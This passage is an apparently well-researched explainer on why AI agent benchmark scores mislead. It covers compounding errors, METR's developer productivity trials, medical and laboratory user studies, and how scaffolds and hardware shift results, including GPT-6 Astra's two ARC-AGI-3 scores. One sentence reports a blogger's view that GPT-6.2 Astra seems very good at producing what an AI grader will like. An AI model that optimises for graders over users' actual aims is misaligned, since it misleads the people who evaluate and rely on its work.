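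Current models also score low in other fields on benchmarks that demand nearly complete work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests tax work, which requires the agent to investigate a client's records and spot problems the client may have missed. When passing requires at least 95% of the marks, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes on 10.8% of attempts. Surge AI sells data to AI developers, so its interests resemble those of the GDPx partners. Another of its benchmarks tests reasoning over long professional documents. The best model on it, Gemini 4 Neon from late 2026, meets every criterion for 33.4% of tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*.

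The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, uses a test closer to the one METR gave its maintainers. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept an AI's version of each of 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to do. At launch the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of them. Like METR's patches, that result came from 2025 agents and doesn't show how current ones would score.

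An all-or-nothing rule can be too harsh. A tax return with one wrong figure is wrong, but a colleague can fix a clumsy chart in a market report in a minute. How strict the rule should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how likely somebody is to notice it in time.

### Small errors over many steps

Long jobs are hard to get completely right even for a system that rarely makes a mistake. Suppose that a job has *n* steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, then:

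chance that the whole job is right = 0.9ⁿ

If each step succeeds or fails independently, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a three-step job correctly 73% of the time and a twenty-step job 12% of the time. To finish the twenty-step job correctly 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

Actual agents can do much better than this because they can catch mistakes. When a program crashes, for example, the agent can read the error message and try again. The table assumes the same 10% error rate and shows what happens if the agent fixes some of its errors before they matter.

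| Share of errors repaired | Effective success per step | Three steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 73% | 12% |
| Half | 95% | 86% | 36% |
| Nine in ten | 99% | 97% | 82% |

Errors also tend to cluster in certain jobs, which can raise the share of jobs completed without a mistake. An agent that makes no errors on half of its twenty-step jobs and gets only 80% of the steps right on the other half still averages 90% per step. It completes about 51% of the jobs without a mistake, because it gets through all of the first half and almost none of the second.

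But agents can also do worse than the formula predicts. A success rate measured on separate, tidy steps may not hold late in a long job, when the agent has more earlier work to keep track of and more parts to fit together. If success per step falls from 90% to 80% for the last ten of twenty steps, the chance of a perfect result drops from 12% to about 4%. An agent can also damage good work while trying to repair something else. And it can only repair errors it notices. If it takes an input from the wrong spreadsheet, no error message appears, and all the later arithmetic can be correct even though the result is wrong.

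### Half the time or four times in five

METR measured a time horizon of about an hour at a 50% success rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model in the 18-issue study. Requiring an 80% success rate from the same model on the same set of tasks cut the horizon by three-quarters, to about 15 minutes, according to METR's original time-horizon paper from March 2025.

METR estimates both figures from a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. For this model, the two horizons fit a simple version of the curve:

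chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + task length ÷ 60 minutes)

The curve gives a success rate of 50% at 60 minutes and 80% at 15 minutes. If it holds for shorter tasks, the 90% horizon would be just under seven minutes. An agent that fails at a constant rate per minute and succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks would have a similar 80% horizon, about 19 minutes.

The curve also gives a 43% chance of success on a 1.3-hour task, close to the 38% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved on open-source issues of that average length. METR regards this as good evidence that the issues were no harder than its usual tasks when automated tests do the grading. But none of the 15 patches its staff reviewed was ready to merge. An 80% horizon therefore addresses only part of the problem, because it shows how long a task can be if the agent has to pass more often, but the standard for passing stays the same.

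A 50% horizon may be enough when somebody can discard the failures, as with repeated attempts at a repair. For work that is slow to check, even an 80% success rate may be too low, because nobody knows which one in five results is wrong.

### Do these gaps close?

One could object that the researchers made the work unnecessarily hard for the agents. A company would let a reviewer comment on a patch and send it back. It would also tell the agent about its coding standards and use a newer model. METR accepts much of this. It thinks better prompts and other elicitation could probably resolve many of the code quality problems, and its earlier study used a basic scaffold with little tuning.

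Feedback could make a large difference. In a hypothetical case, if maintainers accept half of an agent's patches at first, and each round of comments makes half of the rest acceptable, they will have accepted 75% after one round and about 88% after two. However, each round takes up a maintainer's time. METR has suggested a study comparing how long agents and people take to reach a finished patch, including time spent on review and revision.

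Comments also help only with faults the reviewer can see. Missing documentation is obvious to a maintainer, and an agent can easily add it. An outdated debt figure in a valuation is much harder to spot, and a reviewer who has to trace every input back through the files may end up redoing most of the work.

The evidence for newer models is stronger. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about twice as high on GDPx in late November 2026 as GPT-6 Astra had at the start of the month, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, up from 8.5% for Fable 5.1. Refusals complicate the comparison for OpenAI's models. Kan and colleagues found that the newer Astra has weaker safety filters, but that the model itself refuses tasks the old filters blocked. Still, both developers nearly doubled their scores on long, difficult tasks, so a gap measured on models from 2025 should not be assumed to hold for those of late 2026.

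The new Astra scores higher but is no easier to use. Kan and colleagues rank it first but call it bad at software engineering, and they describe OpenAI's newest models as "extremely unpleasant to work with". The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will like. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded at the launch that the company had more to do to make its models "nice to work with".

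These are impressions, and Kan and colleagues suspect that many of the model's critics don't give it problems hard enough to show its strengths. But the critics' complaint that it misjudges what people want describes the same kind of failing that METR's maintainers found in working code. Repeating the maintainers' blind review with models from late 2026 would show whether the gap has narrowed for software, but nobody has done this yet.

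## What happens when people use the system for real tasks?

The maintainers who reviewed AI patches judged work an agent had done alone. In most deployments, a person decides which jobs to give the AI, describes them, and reads and corrects the output. Each of these steps takes time and can go wrong, so you can't tell from a model's score what a person will achieve with the model.

The effect on working time is the easiest to calculate. Suppose that a person gives a task to an AI, checks the result and does the task by hand if the AI has failed. Then, on average:

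time with AI = time to ask + time to check + (failure rate × time to do it by hand)

Whether an agent saves time depends on how often it succeeds and how quickly the user could do the task alone. Suppose an engineer would need 60 minutes to repair a login page. With an agent, she spends 5 minutes describing the fault and 15 checking the repair, and she does the repair herself if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds half the time, the job takes 50 minutes on average. If it succeeds only 30% of the time, the average is 62 minutes, and she would be better off without it. A colleague who knows the code well and could repair the page in 20 minutes would lose time even with the agent that succeeds half the time, because the job would take him 30 minutes on average.

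This calculation assumes that people describe the task fully and notice when the AI has failed, which they often don't.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 tasks that they wanted to do anyway, averaging two hours each. For nearly every task, METR then allowed or forbade AI at random, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

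Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. On a task that takes an hour without AI, they would have taken about 71 minutes with it and thought they had taken 48. Outside experts also wrongly expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

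The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, with or without AI, so they could tell a long task from a short one, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Davison, in *Does AI really make coding faster?*, quotes Nate Rush, who helped run the trial, as saying that it does "not fully speak to" the reasons. Some of the programmers said that working with AI took less effort, and perhaps easier work feels faster, but that is a guess.

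In METR's analysis of 143 hours of screen recordings, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI, but they spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well, as the formula would predict for people who work quickly by hand.

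The size of the slowdown is uncertain. Tasks done with AI took 34% longer on average, but the programmers' own forecasts suggested that those tasks were slightly harder, and METR's estimate after adjusting for this was 19%. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time.

### When people refuse to work without AI

In August 2025 METR began another trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. The trial included 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published separate estimates for programmers who had taken part before and those who had not.

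| Period and group | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither rules out that AI made no difference. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were missing from the data. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20.

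Random assignment cannot correct for people holding back the tasks that AI speeds up most, because it applies only to the tasks they submit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 15.7, a saving of 21.5%. If the programmer holds back those three tasks, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of only 5%.

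Some programmers were less likely to finish a task without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people tend to abandon the slowest tasks, the remaining ones make work without AI look faster than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more people refuse to take part. Programmers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

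One weakness in METR's argument is that people refuse because of what they expect from AI, and the programmers in the earlier trial expected it to save them time when it didn't. However, programmers are unlikely to mistake a 20-hour task for a two-hour one. METR believes that AI was helping programmers more by early 2026 than a year before, although it calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. The 19% slowdown is therefore best treated as a result about the tools of early 2025, and it probably no longer holds for newer models.

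There is less reason to think that people have become better at judging their own speed. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more *valuable* their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week without the project benefiting much. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

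This choice of tasks also affects estimates that don't rely on people's own judgement. METR took 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff in January 2026 and had a language model estimate how long the same work would have taken by hand. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain. It examined one person's work more closely and found that about 47% of the estimated manual time was for work they would not have done without AI. The records also leave out everything the staff did without the tool. Someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done, even if all the extra code is worth having.

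### Members of the public with a medical question

People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms usually can't test the answer, as programmers can by running the code. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied how well 1,298 adults in the UK could use chatbots to decide what care they needed. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday problems, such as a persistent headache. Participants chose a level of care on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

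The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios and asked them the same questions directly.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
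|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | odds 1.76 times those of people using the models | no significant difference from people using the models |

People named relevant conditions less often with a chatbot than without one. The odds ratio implies that at most about 48% of answers from people without a chatbot named a relevant condition, about half the rate of the models alone.

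When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In transcripts of their conversations with people, they did so about 69% of the time, and fewer than 35% of the people's final answers included one. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points before the model gave its advice and by at least another 34 afterwards.

Much of the earlier loss came from information people left out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later. But the models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

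The later loss came from people having to choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Standard tests did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. Tests with simulated patients, played by GPT-4o, did not predict the results either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did badly on different scenarios. They also varied too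 little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. This is a reason for caution about other benchmarks with simulated users, including τ-bench.

Participants in the study read about symptoms they didn't have, without the worry that might make a sick person describe them more carefully or less clearly. The models tested alone received a complete description written by doctors, which no patient provides, so 95% was never a realistic target for participants using a model. Medical training may not close the gap between people using a model and the model alone. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone.

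All three models date from 2024, and newer ones could change the results. More medical knowledge would hardly help the models name conditions, since they already did so 95% of the time when given the full scenario. They have more room to improve at choosing the level of care. A model that asks for missing symptoms, as a doctor does, and then gives one clear recommendation might recover much of what was lost in conversation. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users would do any better, and only another trial with people could show that.

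### Novices in a laboratory

Safety researchers worry that AI could help untrained people carry out dangerous laboratory work, because models now outperform experts on some biology benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether models help novices in the laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of tasks. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

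Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference means very little. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the result doesn't show that AI was useless.

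Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all the tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices could do a task without AI, about 14% could do it with AI, but the interval runs from 7% to 26%. This analysis deserves less weight than the planned comparison because the researchers chose it after the trial. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked.

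AI made a clearer difference when novices worked only on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised their accuracy on biology benchmarks from about 5% to over 17%. The tasks and participants differed from those in the laboratory trial, so physical work may not explain the whole difference in results. But a benchmark question already contains the information the model needs, whereas novices at a bench have to work out what to ask and whether to believe the answer. In the laboratory trial, people with AI requested their first materials sooner than people without it but were no more likely to request the right ones, partly because the models often gave them incorrect details. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

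Unlike the programmers, the novices who had AI became less convinced that it was helping as they used it. Over the same period, from the second week to the eighth, the novices without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Models have improved since August 2025, and more practised users, or users with better software tools, could get better results from them. Even for the models tested, the trial doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter. At the top of the interval, AI more than doubles the success rate, and a safety decision has to account for that possibility.

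### From more code to more software

Even when AI makes a person faster, their work may have to wait for somebody else. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a working paper from May that has not been peer reviewed, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted AI tools. It compared each developer with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work on their own.

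| Measure of output | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. In METR's trial of early 2025, programmers who could use AI wrote 47% more code per hour that the work was forecast to take, even though they took longer to finish. Releases, which are closer to what users receive, rose by only 30%.

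Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. AI can write code much faster, but people still have to review it, combine it with other work and decide when to release it. The researchers estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, which means that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers. Their kind of model can be illustrated with a single stage in which code and human work count equally and both start at 1:

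output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles and human work stays the same, output rises by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and even unlimited code would not raise it noticeably further. If human work doubled along with the code, output would double.

Because the developers chose when to adopt the tools, some of the increase may have other causes, such as the start of a busy project. The researchers tried to limit this by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They could not measure software quality directly, and the data leaves out most software that companies write for their own use.

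More software also doesn't necessarily mean more use. The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

Newer models may already have eased some of these bottlenecks. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of AI research at Anthropic, where staff use unreleased models. In informal polls, staff estimated that the most capable one made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered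 the staff estimates very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

Doubling the pace of a company's research would still be a much larger effect than a 30% rise in releases, and METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. However, research pace and number of releases are different measures, and METR's estimate may exaggerate the improvement because it relies on tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders also can't verify much of the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

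## How much of a score is due to the scaffold?

The people in those studies used the model through software, such as a code editor or a chat window. This software also affects the results, even when an agent works unsupervised.

### Where the scaffold acts in one run

When an agent sets out to repair the login page, the scaffold first assembles its *instructions* from the problem report, general advice and a description of the tools. Some scaffolds add a list of the project's files. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which classifies coding agents by their source code, notes that the model has to search the code for the fault unless the user directs the agent.

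The model then outputs a request to use a *tool*, for example to search the code for the word "password". The scaffold runs the search and sends back the result. One very simple scaffold, mini-swe-agent, provides only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds, according to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026). With that limit, a slow set of tests might never finish.

The scaffold also controls the model's *memory*. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the scaffold sends it a record of the run so far each time. When the record gets too long, the scaffold may delete the oldest messages or replace them with a summary (compaction). If the deleted messages include the one where the model wrote that a second page uses the same login code, the model may repair only one of the two pages.

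Scaffolds differ most in their checks and retries. ReAct, a standard design, repeats a cycle in which the model acts and receives the result. Before each action, METR's Triframe prompts the model for strategic advice, then for several possible actions, then for ratings of those actions. It carries out only the highest-rated action.

Finally, the scaffold sets *limits* on the number of turns, the running time and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). An agent that reaches a limit one edit away from a correct repair scores zero, the same as an agent that never found the right file.

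### Measurements that seem to conflict

Researchers measure how much these choices matter by keeping the model and tasks the same and changing the scaffold. Epoch AI reports how scores on SWE-bench Verified differ between scaffolds. In February 2026, METR compared its own scaffolds with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tests two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tests five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark where an assistant has to search the web and read files. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* covers three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks.

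| Study | Models | Effect of changing the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Starace | Claude Opus 4.7, harder tasks | 28 points |
| Starace | GPT-5.5, harder tasks | 6 points |
| Epoch AI | Kimi K2 Thinking | up to 15 points |
| Epoch AI | GPT-5 | up to 11 points |
| Vats and Golev | Qwen 3.6 Plus, MiniMax M2.5 | 0 to 8 points |
| METR | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 | no significant change in time horizon |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, Inkling | 0.3% of the variation in success (model: 2.7%) |

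These results conflict less than they seem to, because the gain from switching scaffolds depends a lot on how good the weaker one is. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. On METR's tasks, Claude Code gave the same model no advantage over ReAct. When METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%.

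METR compared Claude Code and Codex with strong scaffolds of its own. Preliminary tests suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR compared Claude Code with ReAct and Codex with Triframe. Claude Code and Codex are also meant for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a report and an offer to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user.

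METR's method could also miss a moderate difference. On the simple time-horizon curve given earlier, raising the success rate on tasks at the horizon from 50% to 60% lengthens the horizon by half. METR's confidence intervals are often much wider than that, so its result does not rule out a gain of several percentage points.

Starace's 28 points, on the other hand, probably overstate the effect of the scaffold's design. With Opus 4.7, ReAct scored lowest, at 56%, while a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater scored 84%. But ReAct had a different web tool and no text editor, so the gap reflects the tools as well as how the work was organised. It also excludes runs spoiled by a software error that affected Anthropic's models. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points.

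Scores on small tests are noisy. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench varied by up to four tasks between scaffolds. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored two tasks higher when it repeated the same 15 tasks with the same scaffold and nothing else changed. Reporting only the largest of many differences between scaffolds exaggerates the scaffold's effect.

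### Do better models need the scaffold less?

Epoch AI finds that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, gives figures consistent with this. GPT-4o solved 23.2% of software issues in one scaffold and 38.8% in another, while the scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Some of that range may come from the difference between the two Claude models. A strong model can recover from a poorly designed tool or an unhelpful instruction, and a model that already solves most of the tasks has less room to improve.

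Starace registered the same prediction before collecting data, and it failed on the harder GAIA tasks, where the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from the elaborate scaffolds. A model's family was a better guide to how much it gained. All three Claude models did better with a planner, actor and rater than with ReAct, but for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the difference was within the margin of error. Starace ran every model with extended reasoning switched off, so these results may not carry over to normal use.

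A scaffold can help one model and hinder another, so changing the scaffold can change how models rank. *Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many of them in both a general scaffold and one built for the benchmark. On GAIA, only about 58% of pairs of models kept their order when the scaffold changed, where 50% would be expected from two unrelated rankings. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the order mostly stayed the same.

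*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that agreement between scaffolds also depends on the benchmark. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it estimates 0.15 for a web-browsing benchmark and 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research. Even on CORE-Bench Hard, Gundlach and colleagues found that the models that did best in the benchmark's own scaffold were not the best in Claude Code, so high average agreement doesn't guarantee that any two scaffolds will agree.

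Overall scores can hide some of a scaffold's effect. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that a new scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its total. If an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks with each of two scaffolds, but only 35 of them are the same tasks, then 30 tasks have different outcomes even though the total is the same.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that scaffolds explain more of the variation in their data than models do, while *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found that models explained nine times as much as scaffolds. The two analyses measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues compared scores at a given cost, which may remove part of the models' contribution, since stronger models often cost more. They also used one general scaffold as the baseline for specialised scaffolds, and acknowledge that a different baseline would change the results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2*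 compared three scaffolds that could all do the same kind of job. If about half the runs succeeded, the 0.3% of variation it attributed to scaffolds would still mean that scaffolds typically scored about 3 percentage points above or below their average.

Two capable scaffolds therefore often give scores within about ten points of each other. A much larger gap is a reason to check whether one scaffold lacks something the task requires.

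### The same score at a different price

In Vats and Golev's study, the scaffold had its largest effect on token use. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although their success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, or four tasks out of 50. The scaffolds also failed in different ways, whichever model they ran. When Goose got stuck, it usually stopped. OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution, which a user would have to catch.

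The factor of 40 may be too high. Goose records tokens differently from the other two scaffolds, which Vats and Golev list as a limitation. With the Qwen model, Goose's reported total averages about 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for a scaffold that keeps sending the model its instructions and a record of the run. OpenCode's total averages about 26,000. If Goose counted only part of what it sent, the true ratio could be much smaller.

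Other studies confirm that the tokens, time and money a task takes can vary a lot between scaffolds. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in a scaffold called Pi, though GLM-5.3 used about the same number in every scaffold. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests investment-banking work, also found that the scaffold had a modest effect on quality and a large one on running time. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs differed about a hundredfold at the same accuracy, but only in the most extreme cases.

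### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another. The score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people, so it is not the percentage of games solved.

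The dispute behind the two scores had begun in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, as in its own products. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens.

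ARC Prize used both approaches for Astra. In its Standard scaffold, the model decides which notes to carry forward. Its Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, including these four.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
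| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores came from different effort levels, because ARC Prize reported the best result for each scaffold. The gap between the scaffolds is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort. With the adapter, Astra scored above 96% even with no extra reasoning, so its lower scores in the Standard scaffold seem to be mostly due to not having a record of its own thinking. The maximum-effort run also cost less with the adapter, at $17,332 compared with $26,098.

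The 62.7% score shows how Astra compares with other companies' models in the same minimal scaffold, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The 99.9% score shows what Astra can do in these games with the memory features OpenAI designed for it, which is closer to what customers get if their software uses the same features. Neither score shows that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and ARC Prize said it was not claiming that. Unlike much real work, the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

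OpenAI led its launch announcement with the 99.9% score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different scaffolds. The nearest figure for Sol with similar memory features is OpenAI's 38.3%, but that came from the public games, while Astra's scores came from a partly private set.

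Some reports did better. On launch day, Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (2026) gave both scores and explained the difference. Others got details wrong. The adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests, but Infobae's *El récord de GPT-6 Astra en ARC-AGI-3 dependió de un ajuste clave* (2026) said that it let the model keep information from one attempt to the next, which would have meant practising the games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* mentioned "heavy prompt optimization", but neither memory feature involves the wording of the prompt.

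The model matters too, so TNW's headline is also an overstatement. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored far below 99.9% with its reasoning kept and its history compacted. But high scores are not unique to Astra. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level in a scaffold that Nvidia built. ARC Prize now publishes labelled results from both of its scaffolds.

### Machines and providers

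Two testers with the same model and scaffold can still get different scores if their computers differ. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks each come with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic ran one Claude model under six settings, from strict enforcement of those amounts to no limit. The model's success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement.

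Extra resources reduced crashes and let the agent use methods that need a lot of memory. Under strict enforcement of the resource limits, 5.8% of the tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, for instance when a program briefly used too much memory and the system shut it down. Tripling the allowance cut this to 2.1%, but success barely changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, success rose faster than errors fell, since the agent could now use the memory-heavy methods. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a lot of software. With little memory, the run ends during the installation, but a model that writes the code for the mathematics itself can succeed.

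The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless testers have documented and matched their set-ups. This threshold is a useful minimum, but many scaffold effects are larger than 3 points.

The scaffold can even interfere with the grader. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two scaffolds used a different version of Node (a program that runs JavaScript) than the grader did. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt part of the software for the scaffold's version, and the grader crashed.

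Testers of open-weight models also have to choose a provider, because many companies offer access to the same model. Epoch AI ran several models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, and found that every model's score varied by provider. Some providers cut answers off early or returned nothing. Others refused requests when they were busy, and Epoch AI counted an answer as wrong if the request still failed after three retries. One provider never received the setting for GPT-OSS's reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Such faults affected newer models more, so the first independent scores after a release may be too low.

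The way software connects to a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI cites a claim by the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on τ-bench through the company's own interface than through the standard one. If that figure is right, a buyer who connects through the standard interface could be using a much weaker product than the one announced.

### When a small budget hides ability

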